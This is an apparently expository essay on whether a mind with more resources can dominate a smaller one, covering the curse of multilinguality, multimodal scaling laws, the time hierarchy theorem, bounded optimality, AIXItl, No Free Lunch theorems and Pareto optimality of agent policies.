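A network that learns several languages has to fit all of them into the same parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) called the drop in performance from adding too many languages the "curse of multilinguality". They trained networks of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages and tested whether the networks could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for languages with little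 training text. Beyond that, performance fell in all languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

They then made the networks wider as they added languages. A wider network with 30 languages did as well as the original with 7, but an even wider one with 100 still lagged behind. They blamed the vocabulary, a list of 150,000 word fragments shared by all the languages. It had not grown with the network, and a larger budget only helps if it includes more of whatever is in short supply.

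The final model, XLM-R, was larger, learned from far more text and covered 100 languages. On a test in 15 languages, it scored higher in every language than two earlier models that covered only those 15. It therefore dominated both on this task set, despite having 85 other languages to learn. It did not dominate RoBERTa, a model trained only on English, which scored 91.3% in English to XLM-R's 89.1%. RoBERTa scored lower in the other 14 languages, even with the questions translated into English, so the two are incomparable.

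These comparisons mix differences in size, data and design. Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, separated some of these differences in a study of networks that read text as images of writing. They increased the total amount of training in proportion to the number of languages, so that each language always got the same amount. When a network with 86 million parameters went from 4 languages to 16, it got worse at the original 4 on all five benchmarks. The only change for those 4 languages was that they now shared the network's parameters with 12 others.

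A network with 307 million parameters, trained on the same 16 languages, more than made up for this loss. On the 4 original languages, it beat the small 4-language network on all five benchmarks. It also beat a small English-only network in English, even though that network was trained on four times as much English text. On a collection of English tests, the large 16-language network scored 79.6, the English-only network 78.7 and the small 16-language network 73.3.

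To achieve this improvement, the large network used about 3.6 times as many parameters as the small 4-language one and 4 times as much training data, which comes to roughly 14 times the computation if computation grows in proportion to both. In scripts on which none of the networks had trained, the large network did no better than the small 4-language one at classifying sentences and did worse than all the smaller multilingual networks at analysing grammar, so it no longer dominates if the task set includes such scripts.

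Averages can hide such exceptions. XLM-R had a better average than the pixel networks on all five benchmarks, so it dominated them by that measure. But on languages that have little text and differ greatly from anything in the models' training data, the pixel networks did better in every writing system tested. XLM-R did about as well as guessing in scripts that its vocabulary doesn't cover.

### How much extra capacity a language needs

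Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how much a model has to grow in order to learn more languages without getting worse at the ones it has. The project comprised 774 training runs. For this question, they used networks of 11 sizes, from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and mixtures of up to 50 languages in equal amounts. They measured each network's loss, its error in predicting text, and fitted the formula

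L = L∞ + p·K^φ/N^α + q·K^ψ/D^β.

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) in the language under test. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, and the other letters are fitted constants.

The two exponents on K, the number of languages, describe the tradeoff. The estimate of φ is 0.11, so adding languages increases the part of the loss that comes from limited model size. The estimate of ψ is −0.04, so adding languages slightly reduces the part that comes from limited data, because training on one language improves performance on others. With a fixed network and a fixed total amount of text, adding languages makes the model worse at each language overall, since each also gets less text of its own.

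Covering r times as many languages at the same loss takes the least compute when both parts of the loss return to their old values. This requires r^(φ/α) times as many parameters and r^(1+ψ/β) times as many tokens in total. For four times as many languages, Longpre and colleagues get 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the tokens, which is 32% less text per language.

This is a dominance condition much like the budget ratio above. The larger model ties with the smaller one on the old languages and is better at the new ones. If the languages had nothing in common, covering four times as many would take four networks and therefore four times the parameters, so the lower figure of 1.4 reflects how much the languages share.

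Sharing one network saves much less computation than it saves parameters. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the shared network, with 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the tokens, takes about 3.8 times the original computation. Training four separate networks, each as large as the original and covering as many languages, would take 4 times the original computation.

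The fitted law also describes an average over languages, which can hold steady while some languages do worse. English needed the most extra computation under multilingual training, probably because training on other languages helps English less than training on English helps them. In a comparison of language pairs, languages with the same script interfered with each other less than those with different scripts. Help was often one-sided, and across all pairs, how much one language helped another had almost no correlation with how much it was helped in return. Larger networks reduced the interference between badly matched pairs.

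### Is the number of languages really the problem?

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) doubt that it is. They trained networks with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always 40% English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 of them. When rarer languages got extra weight, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707.

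They conclude that the trouble comes from limited capacity and too much poor-quality text in rare languages. This conflicts with ATLAS less than it seems to. When languages are kept in their natural proportions, the ones added last are rare and make up very little of the training data, whereas Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal amount. The comparison also starts at 25 languages, so it can't show how much the first 25 lowered performance.

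Another of their experiments comes close to a direct test of acquisition and allocation. They trained networks with 1.1 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, raising English above about 40% increased the loss in the other languages. They then kept the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, so the total grew. Performance in the other languages hardly suffered even when English made up 60% of the data, a share that had been harmful when the total was fixed.

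Even at the fixed budget, the networks' scores on benchmark tests in the other languages didn't fall, although the loss got worse. A coarse measurement, such as these scores or the pass mark in the earlier recall test, can fail to show a tradeoff that a finer one shows.

More training data doesn't always stop a fixed-size model from getting worse as it covers more languages. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied the task of rewriting nonstandard spellings, such as those in social media posts, in standard form. A fixed-size model's performance fell by about 40% by the time it covered 12 languages, even though the training data grew with each language. With total data capped, performance fell by about 52%, so the additional data prevented only a small part of the loss. The experiment doesn't show whether the rest was due to fewer parameters per language, less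 training on each language or interference between languages.

*Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these results. Languages share many of a network's parameters, but each also needs some of its own. A small network runs out of room for these, while a large one may be barely affected.

*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, in principle, the capacity of the space in which a network represents meanings has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep the quality perfect. Going from 10 languages to 100 would then take no more additional capacity than going from 1 to 10. But the same paper finds that trained models do get worse as languages are added, by an amount that depends on the data, the computation and the method of evaluation. Part of the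 measured tradeoff may therefore come from imperfect training rather than a lack of capacity.

### Speech, images and text

Speech recordings and written text, or photographs and computer code, have much less in common than two languages do, so they should compete harder for a network's capacity. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied this competition in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, with over 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, or modalities. They converted all the data into tokens so that one network could learn all seven.

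For seven pairs of modalities, they compared a network trained on both with two networks of the same size trained on one each. Their formula for the loss of the joint network is

joint loss = average of the two separate losses − C + p/N^α + q/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is now the total data and the constants are specific to each pair. C stands for the benefit of whatever the two modalities have in common. The last two terms represent competition, and they shrink as the network and its data grow. The modalities compete as long as these terms add up to more than C, and help each other once they add up to less.

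For speech and text, the formula predicted that competition would end at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this by training a network with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. Its joint loss was lower than the average loss of two networks of the same size, each trained on only one modality. If the network had shared no components between speech and text, each modality would have had only half as many parameters as in the separate networks.

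The competition also appeared during training. In a network with 2.7 billion parameters, the predictions for speech stopped improving for about 15,000 training steps. Such pauses became less common as the networks got larger.

The result has two weaknesses. The formula compares averages, so the joint network could have improved at text but got worse at speech, in which case it would not dominate a speech specialist. The crossing point is also partly a product of the formula. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that it exists because the formula treats C as a constant. The competition terms shrink towards zero, so any positive C guarantees that the modalities eventually help each other. The 30-billion-parameter run is evidence for speech and text, but for the other pairs the formula is only an extrapolation.

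More recent work disagrees about what happens at larger sizes. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* describes an experiment by Shukor and colleagues, who trained 457 image–text models in 2025. Designs that combined images and text early did better in small models, but the differences mostly disappeared in larger ones. The paper takes this as a hint that images and text also begin to help each other at some size. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues instead that interference appears in large models, because vision improves more slowly with size than language does. I don't find this a convincing argument against dominance. If both improve with size, even at different rates, a larger model can be better than a smaller one at each. The argument would need to show that learning from images makes a large model worse at language than a smaller one.

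To settle this, researchers would need to measure the effect on each modality separately. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) takes a step toward this with a formula that has a separate term for each modality's effect on each of the others. This allows text to help with images more than images help with text. The formula also has a term for interference among three modalities at once. It predicted new results better than versions without these terms.

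### Specialising a small model

Developers can also move a trained model's capacity from one ability to another. In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (2023), Yao Fu and colleagues further trained networks of up to 11 billion parameters on step-by-step maths solutions written by GPT-3.5, a much larger model. The small networks got better at mathematical reasoning and worse at general tasks. Fu and colleagues suggested that a large model has enough capacity to spread over many tasks, while a small one has to concentrate its capacity.

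This looks like a shift from an even split towards 90/10. But the networks may have lost some of their general ability only because the extra training was almost all maths, and a better mixture might have preserved more of it. The experiment shows that specialising this way reduced general ability, but it doesn't show that the networks were on the frontier before or after.

General training can also help a specialist. Longpre and colleagues took networks with 2 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 420 languages and trained them further on just one. At first these networks did better than networks of the same size trained on that language from scratch, which overtook them only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. This shows that much of what a network learns from other languages is useful for the one it ends up specialising in, at least until it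 has seen a great deal of text in that language. The comparison leaves out the compute used for the original multilingual training, so it doesn't show that producing a specialist this way takes less compute overall.

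## Whether a mind with more resources can do everything a smaller one can

The budget condition above assumed that a mind can copy a rival's abilities without overhead. If so, a mind with slightly more resources than its rival could always dominate it, however much abilities trade off. Software comes close to this. With an emulator, a program that imitates another machine, a new computer can play every game written for an old console and still do its own work.

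Applied to minds, the reasoning has four premises:

1. The larger mind can hold a complete copy of the smaller one.
2. It can run the copy whenever the copy would do best.
3. It can afford the *overhead*, the extra resources it spends to reproduce what the smaller mind does.
4. Holding the copy doesn't make it worse at anything else.

If all four are true, the larger mind does at least as well as the smaller one on every task, and it dominates if it also does better on at least one. We can call this the containment argument. Computer scientists have proved several versions of it, which require very different amounts of extra resources.

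### The same mind, run faster

In the easiest case, the larger mind is the smaller one on faster hardware, so it has no copy to store and no choice to make. Bostrom calls an extreme version of this a speed superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a system with the abilities of a typical human mind but far greater speed. In a 2009 piece for the website Edge, Bostrom called speed the most obvious advantage of machines, but thought that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more.

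A faster version of a mind, such as the sped-up human mind on Kelly's list, dominates the original when some tasks are timed, as long as it can also wait. If it couldn't wait, it would lose at tasks where acting early is penalized, such as a race with a starter's pistol.

The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) finds it hard to see how speed as such makes a program more intelligent, since enough parallel processors can always supply more speed. But parallel processing doesn't speed up every task. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one. Even if Wilks is right about the word "intelligence", the faster mind still dominates on a task set that includes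 deadlines.

In *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a discussion thread from the same group, a commenter points out that people can work through any computer program by hand, and asks whether a mind of higher quality is then just a faster one. With unlimited time and memory, a person and a computer could each do any computation the other can. But at one step per second, a person would need about 32,000 years to do what a computer doing a trillion steps per second does in one second.

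*Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, summarises a different objection to speed, made by Kelly. He thinks faster thought wouldn't speed up progress much, because progress would soon have to wait for slower processes. The faster mind would then have a smaller lead, but it wouldn't fall behind.

### More time solves strictly more problems

Faster hardware clearly lets a program finish sooner. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that extra time also makes new problems solvable. Let DTIME(f(n)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in on the order of f(n) steps, where n is the length of the input. A sharper version of their result, the time hierarchy theorem, states that

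DTIME(f(n)) ⊊ DTIME(g(n)) whenever f(n) log f(n) grows more slowly than g(n).

The symbol ⊊ means that the second set contains everything in the first and something more. The first part is easy, because a program that meets the shorter time limit also meets the longer one. For the second part, we need a problem that fits within the longer limit but not the shorter. Leaving aside some details about constants, the proof constructs one as follows:

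1. Write a program N that takes the text of any program M as its input.
2. N runs M on M's own text and stops it after f(n) steps.
3. If M has answered yes by then, N answers no. Otherwise N answers yes.

Suppose some program M solved the same problem as N within f(n) steps. Given its own text, M would have to give the same answer as N. But N gives the opposite of M's answer on that input, so no such M exists.

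N takes longer than the programs it imitates because it has to look up their instructions and count their steps. This extra work is the source of the logarithm, which is about 20 (in base 2) for a run of a million steps. The logarithmic factor applies to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. On models closer to real computers, a constant factor is enough. A similar theorem holds for memory.

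The theorem compares time budgets, not individual minds. Every problem solvable with the smaller budget is solvable with the larger one, but each may need its own program, and the theorem doesn't provide a single program that solves them all. The theorem also applies only to time limits that a machine can count out for itself. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin showed that, for some limits that don't meet this condition, even an enormous extension makes no new problem solvable.

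### Running many programs in alternation

One system can match many specialists by storing all their programs and running them in turn, one step each. If there are n programs and the fastest solves the problem in T steps, alternation solves it in about nT steps, plus the time spent switching between programs. A machine n times as fast therefore matches the best of the n programs on every problem, even if nobody knows in advance which one that is. It also needs enough memory for all of them.

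If the machine knows which program to run, it needs only enough time to run that one. With 100 specialist programs, this saves up to 99% of the computation needed to run them all. The machine still has to store all 100, and training them also took resources.

### One program for many deadlines

Alternation takes the specialists as given. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, asked how a program could compete with every other program that might run on the same machine. They call a program *bounded optimal* if it does as well as any program can on that machine, in the environments it faces. Such programs are hard to find, so they also define a looser standard. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest score of program l on machine M in any environment of complexity n. Then l is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there is a fixed number k such that, in all sufficiently complex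 environments,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′,

where kM is the same machine made k times faster. In other words, the program would be as good as any rival if it only had a faster machine.

In one worked example, a system has three ways of making a decision. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. A deadline falls at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the system must then act on its best answer so far. Running the first method and then the second is as good as any program for this deadline.

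Russell and Subramanian compare it with a universal program designed without knowledge of the deadline. This program runs whatever would be best for a deadline of 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. Here, it does nothing, then runs the first method twice, then runs the third.

| Moment of the deadline | Tailored program, original machine | Universal program, original machine | Universal program, machine 4 times as fast |
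|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 8 seconds | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average over all 10 seconds | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 |

The universal program is never better than the tailored one on the original machine, and is sometimes worse. On the faster machine, it is at least as good at every moment and usually better, so it dominates if each possible deadline counts as a task.

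A speedup of four is always enough to make up for not knowing the deadline. Suppose a rival needs t seconds. The first deadline in the series that is at least t seconds long is shorter than 2t, and all the runs up to and including it take less than 4t in total. (If the programs in the series themselves need faster machines to match their best rivals, this multiplies the cost.)

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter that reads addresses with neural networks of different sizes and must finish each letter before the next one arrives. Given four times the speed, the universal program had higher throughput and accuracy than the program tailored to each arrival rate.

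This lets a mind with more resources do everything a smaller one can with modest overhead, but only for a single job under different time pressures. The ranking of actions has to stay the same whatever the deadline. To stop at the right time, the program also needs either a signal that the deadline has arrived or a target for the quality of its answer.

### Outranking every program up to a given size

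Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, covers a much wider range of tasks. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. AIXI*tl* is a version that a computer could run in principle. It competes with all programs at most l bits long that take at most time t for each decision, and it works as follows:

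1. Search all possible proofs up to a chosen length, and keep every program for which one of them shows that it never overestimates its own future reward.
2. For each decision, run all the remaining programs for time t. Each produces an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
3. Take the action with the highest estimate.

Hutter proves that AIXI*tl* ranks at least as high as every program that passes the first step. But there are about 2^l programs of length l, so each decision takes time of the order t·2^l, in addition to an even longer one-off computation for the proofs. There are roughly 10^30 programs of 100 bits, which is about the length of a dozen letters of text. If each ran for only a billionth of a second, one decision would take about 40 trillion years.

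An ideal agent would match every rival limited to time t while taking no longer than t itself. Hutter doubts that such an agent exists, and he expects that removing the factor 2^l without losing universality would be very difficult.

Even with this much computation, the guarantee is weaker than dominance, because the ranking compares the programs' estimated rewards, not the rewards they actually earn. A program may act very well even if no proof within the length limit shows that its estimates are not too high. Such a program either fails the first step or has to give estimates so low that AIXI*tl* ignores its advice. It could then beat AIXI*tl* in practice. People would presumably fail the first step too, since they regularly overrate themselves.

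AIXI*tl* can also switch programs between decisions, which is risky if one program has started a plan that only it can finish. Hutter compares this to taking over a chess game from another player, which is usually harder than changing players between games.

### Can the larger mind hold a copy?

All these results assume programs that a machine can read and run. A larger mind may have room for a copy of what a smaller one knows but no way to get it. For example, a human brain has far more neurons than a squirrel's, but it can't copy the squirrel's memory of where it buried its acorns.

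The containment argument can establish less about machines and people than about two AI systems, because developers can copy one AI system into another exactly, but nobody can yet copy a human brain into a computer. A machine would have to match people by other means, such as learning the same tasks itself. The argument doesn't show that any machine will match people on every task. If one did, a faster version of it would dominate them on any set of tasks that includes one with a deadline where the extra speed helps.

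### Choosing which copy to run

In 1976, the computer scientist John Rice named the *algorithm selection problem*, which is to predict from a problem's features which of several available programs will do best on it. Alternation avoids this difficulty by brute force. Making the prediction can be as hard as the original task. Russell and Subramanian note that deciding what to think about is often harder than the problem the thinking is meant to solve.

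If a mind can check answers, it can run several programs and keep the answer that passes. For example, anyone can check a claimed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors. But if two medical programs give different forecasts for the same patient, and a doctor has to choose a treatment today, running both doesn't show the doctor which one to trust.

A small error rate in choosing is enough to prevent dominance. Suppose program P gets 90% of legal questions right and 60% of medical ones, and program Q does the reverse. A larger mind contains both and picks the better one for each question 95% of the time. On legal questions, it scores

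0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%,

which is slightly worse than P. On medical questions, it also scores 88.5%, far better than P. The larger mind averages 88.5% across both fields and P averages only 75%, yet the two are incomparable. For the larger mind to dominate P, it would have to choose perfectly on legal questions or improve on P's answers.

Experience can make it easier for a mind to choose which of its programs to follow. Suppose a mind contains 1,000 programs that predict yes or no, one of which is always right, and it learns the correct answer after each prediction. It can predict what most of its remaining programs predict, then discard every program that was wrong. Each mistake by the majority removes at least half the remaining programs, so the mind makes at most nine mistakes. Nine mistakes hardly matter if the mind faces the same kind of decision thousands of times, but this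 method doesn't help if it faces the decision only once or learns the answer too late.

Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, describe the same difficulty in animals. Mammals have one neural circuit that reacts to predators quickly but inaccurately, and another that is slower but more accurate. Because they have both, their brains must also combine the two outputs or choose between them. Del Giudice and Crespi cite mathematical models in which limited computing resources cause conflicts among the parts of even an optimally designed system.

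The principle that more resources can't hurt has an apparent exception. Some simple rules of thumb, such as choosing a restaurant by price alone, can beat methods that use all the available information, even when those methods have unlimited time. With few or unreliable data, an elaborate method may fit accidental patterns that don't recur, while a simple rule ignores them.

A larger mind could also contain the simple rule, but it would need to know when to use it. Each rule works only in certain kinds of environment, so picking the right one becomes the main challenge. A better method may sometimes make this choice unnecessary. Del Giudice and Crespi report that statistical models that used all the information, but gave some of it very little weight, did better than the simple rules, though the models needed much more computation.

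### Deadlines, distance and upkeep

Computer scientists often ignore constant factors in running time, because if a program takes twice as long as its rival to solve a problem, we can usually wait, unless there is a deadline. Russell and Subramanian point out that deadlines are why their definition makes the machine k times faster rather than giving the program k times longer. They also mention a chess program that would always find the right move but might take 10^50 times too long.

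Whether a larger mind can make up for its overhead depends on how much faster it is than the smaller one. A mind that runs a million times as fast as its rival is still far faster after slowing down by the factor of four for unknown deadlines, or by alternating among 1,000 programs. But AIXI*tl*'s factor, even for programs of just 100 bits, would make it slower than its rival.

A larger mind can be slower because signals have farther to travel. Light travels about 10 centimetres in one cycle of a typical 3-gigahertz processor, so a signal takes at least 1,000 cycles to cross a computer 100 metres wide. If the density of components stays the same, a machine with 1,000 times as many components has 1,000 times the volume and is 10 times as wide, so its longest signal delay is also 10 times as long.

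A larger mind doesn't have to be slower than a smaller one at everything. It can keep a copy of the smaller, faster mind next to its sensors and let the copy act alone in emergencies. Defensive reflexes, such as pulling a hand away from a burning object, work in a similar way. But a reflex usually runs to completion once triggered, so the rest of the brain can do little to correct a false alarm. The larger mind can therefore match the smaller one's reaction time, but it may have to accept some of the smaller one's mistakes.

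A copy can also harm performance on other tasks through its weight or its need for energy. Larger brains are harder to carry, as Del Giudice and Crespi mention, and their energy needs are hard to meet when food is scarce. An animal with a bigger brain might find food more cleverly but starve sooner when there is none. This objection applies mainly to minds that have to carry their own hardware and fuel. A robot that sends its harder problems to a data centre avoids much of it, but it then depends on the connection.

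### When one action has to serve two situations

A mind with unlimited computation may still be unable to tell which of its copies should act. Del Giudice and Crespi imagine two military systems that identify aircraft from pictures. One recognises only a fixed list of models, while the other can add to its list but has to decide whether an unfamiliar shape is a new aircraft or a known one seen from an odd angle.

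Suppose some pictures are truly ambiguous, so that nothing in them or in their context tells the two cases apart. System X always answers "known" and system Y always answers "new". Let p be the share of ambiguous pictures that a third system, Z, labels "new". If we count new aircraft and known aircraft as two tasks, the scores are:

| System | Score on new aircraft | Score on known aircraft |
|---|---|---|
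| X | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 |
| Z | p | 1 − p |

Every system's two scores add up to 1. Z would need a total above 1 to dominate X or Y, so it can't dominate either, however large it is. Even if Z contained complete copies of both, it would still have to give one answer per picture. A faster processor couldn't help, but a better camera could, by making some of the pictures unambiguous.

These examples arise without anyone trying to make Z fail. If an environment is designed to punish a particular agent, it is a separate question whether its tasks should count.

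### Which tradeoffs do more resources relax?

Del Giudice and Crespi classify tradeoffs by four properties of any system that has a function:

- *Performance* is its ability to produce the intended result.
- *Efficiency* is its ability to do so with few resources.
- *Robustness* is its ability to keep performing despite noise, damage and other disturbances.
- *Flexibility* is its ability to perform well on a wide range of inputs.

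A mind with plenty of resources can tolerate being inefficient. So if being less efficient would let it improve two other properties at once, a larger budget makes the tradeoff between those two less severe.

In prediction from noisy data, for example, performance seems to compete with robustness. A complex model can capture the real pattern closely, but its predictions vary a lot with the particular data it learned from, while a simple model varies less but misses part of the pattern. A mind with enough computation can reduce this tradeoff by training many complex models and averaging their predictions.

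If each of n models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

With 25 models and unrelated errors (ρ = 0), the variance falls to a twenty-fifth, so the typical size of this error falls to a fifth. With ρ = 0.1, the typical size falls only to about 37% of the original, and adding more models can't bring it below about 32%. Averaging keeps the complex models' ability to capture the pattern, but it takes 25 times the computation and can't remove errors that all the models share.

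Del Giudice and Crespi distinguish two ways resources can help. Resources may improve both properties while leaving the tradeoff as steep as before, or they may make the tradeoff milder. In most of their examples, the evidence doesn't show which occurs. Either is enough for dominance if the improvement is large.

By contrast, more computation doesn't remove a thermostat's tradeoff between robustness to slow disturbances and robustness to fast ones. A thermostat works by feedback, measuring how far the room is from the set temperature and correcting the difference. If it responds more strongly, it cancels slow changes better, such as those between day and night, but it amplifies fast changes, such as those from another heater being switched on and off every few minutes.

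For a broad class of stable feedback systems, engineers can state it exactly. Let S(ω) be the factor by which the controller multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, so that values below 1 mean it reduces the disturbance. Then

∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upward. If a controller halves disturbances over some range of frequencies, it has to make up for this elsewhere, for instance by doubling them over a range of the same width or multiplying them by about 1.41 over a range twice as wide.

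If we treat each frequency as a task, no controller in this class dominates another. A controller that was at least as good at every frequency and better over some range would have a smaller integral, but the integral is zero for all of them. A faster controller may be able to spread the amplification more thinly over a wider range of frequencies, but it can't eliminate it.

Del Giudice and Crespi mention a conjecture by the biologist Hiroaki Kitano that something similar holds for any biological system facing a broad enough range of disturbances. Nobody has tested the conjecture thoroughly, so the thermostat is poor evidence that minds in general face such a law.

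The thermostat can also avoid the limit with an outdoor thermometer. When the thermometer detects a cold front, the thermostat can turn up the heating before the room cools, whereas a controller that relies on feedback alone can't respond until the room temperature drops.

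## Which tasks have to count

So far we have taken the set of tasks as given. But anyone who doubts that one mind dominates another can ask for more tasks, and if the supposedly dominant mind does worse on even one of them, the claim is false. The two minds then stay incomparable whatever else we test them on. Does any claim of dominance survive if we count every possible task?

### Every search problem

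Three closed boxes are each empty or hold one coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. Three searchers, called Left, Ends and Adaptive, may each open two boxes and keep any coins inside. Left opens box 1 and then box 2, and Ends opens box 1 and then box 3. Adaptive opens box 3 first, then box 2 if it found a coin and box 1 if it didn't.

| Coins in boxes 1, 2, 3 | Left | Ends | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
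| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Across the eight arrangements, each searcher finds no coins twice, one coin four times and two coins twice. Adaptive gains nothing by reacting to what it sees because, whatever is in box 3, boxes 1 and 2 each hold a coin in half of the remaining arrangements.

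Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that the same holds for any finite number of boxes and any finite set of possible contents. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem as

Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))),

where both sums run over every possible problem f. Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that algorithm a finds in its first m tries on f, and c is any rule for turning such a list into a score. The symbol δ equals 1 if its two arguments are the same and 0 otherwise, so each side counts the problems on which an algorithm scores exactly k. Any two algorithms get every score equally often, and their averages are equal if every problem has the same weight. The theorem assumes that an algorithm never tries the same option twice. It counts tries and ignores running time.

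So no search algorithm dominates another over all problems, because the dominant one would have a higher total. This holds even for algorithms that seem designed to do badly. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of a scientist who tests several prediction methods on data that wasn't used to fit them and adopts the one that did worst. Over all possible problems, this scientist does as well as one who adopts the best.

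All algorithms are equal here only because none can do better than guessing. According to a formula from Igel and Toussaint, finding the only coin in a million boxes takes about 500,000 tries on average, whichever method the searcher uses.

The result changes when the problems have some structure. Suppose there are always exactly two coins, in neighbouring boxes, so the only possible arrangements are (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Left finds one coin in the first arrangement and two in the second, while Ends finds one in each, so Left dominates Ends. Left and Adaptive are still incomparable.

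Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper theorem that says exactly when a smaller set of equally likely problems still makes all algorithms equal. The set must be *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the contents of the boxes in any of its arrangements always gives an arrangement in the set. The set of two arrangements fails this test, because shuffling can produce (1, 0, 1). With three boxes, 15 of the 255 possible sets pass, and with four boxes, 31 of 65,535 do. Real problems usually fail the test, since similar options tend to have similar values. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that the theorem has no counterpart when the options are real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

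Wolpert says that he and Macready used the equal weighting to show that an algorithm's success depends on how well it fits the problems it faces, not to describe the world. He also warns that knowing the real world is structured isn't enough to identify which algorithm suits that structure. This warning is useful to people who design algorithms, but it gives no reason to think that two minds facing the same structured world must deal with it equally well.

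### Every computable environment

A search algorithm only picks from a list of options. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a similar result for agents whose actions affect what happens next. At each step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. Its score in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

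A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it. Leike and Hutter proved that if the task set includes every environment a computer program could produce, every policy is Pareto optimal. The proof supposes that some policy, which we can call the challenger, dominates another, the incumbent, and derives a contradiction:

1. If the challenger scores higher somewhere, the two must behave differently. So there is some history that both could produce, after which they choose different actions for the first time.
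2. Build an environment that replays the observations and rewards of this history.
3. When the two policies part ways, the environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the incumbent's action, and a reward of 0 forever after any other.
4. The incumbent scores higher in this environment, so the challenger doesn't dominate it after all.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because they reward one policy and punish its rivals. Suppose the incumbent is a rock, whose policy is to do nothing. The first step counts for 1/2 of the score, the second for 1/4, the third for 1/8 and so on. If a brilliant machine also does nothing for two steps and acts on the third, it scores 0.25 less than the rock in the rock's buddy environment. If it acts on the first step, it scores 0 and the rock scores 1.

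So no mind, human or machine, dominates a rock over all computable environments. If this were evidence against superhuman AI, it would be equally good evidence against the claim that people are smarter than rocks.

We can't avoid the result by leaving out complicated environments, because a buddy environment only has to follow a short script and check one action. Phones are an everyday example. Each of us is probably the world's best at unlocking our own phone, because it opens for whoever enters one arbitrary code. Nobody counts this as a sign of intelligence, so in practice people already exclude such tasks.

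### Balanced Pareto optimality

Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proved in 2002 that an agent is Pareto optimal if it gives every environment a positive weight and maximises its weighted average reward. AIXI, the ideal agent described above, is one such agent. A policy that dominated one of these agents would have a higher weighted average, which is impossible because the agent already maximises it. Leike and Hutter's theorem later showed that a rock is Pareto optimal too, so the property doesn't set these agents apart.

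Hutter had already called Pareto optimality only a necessary condition for a good agent. He pointed out that a large gain in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few. Dominance doesn't allow this exchange, so he also considered a comparison that does. Let Vᵢ be the agent's expected reward in environment i, Vᵢ′ a rival's, and wᵢ the weight of that environment. The agent has *balanced Pareto optimality* if, for every rival,

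Σ wᵢ(Vᵢ − Vᵢ′) ≥ 0.

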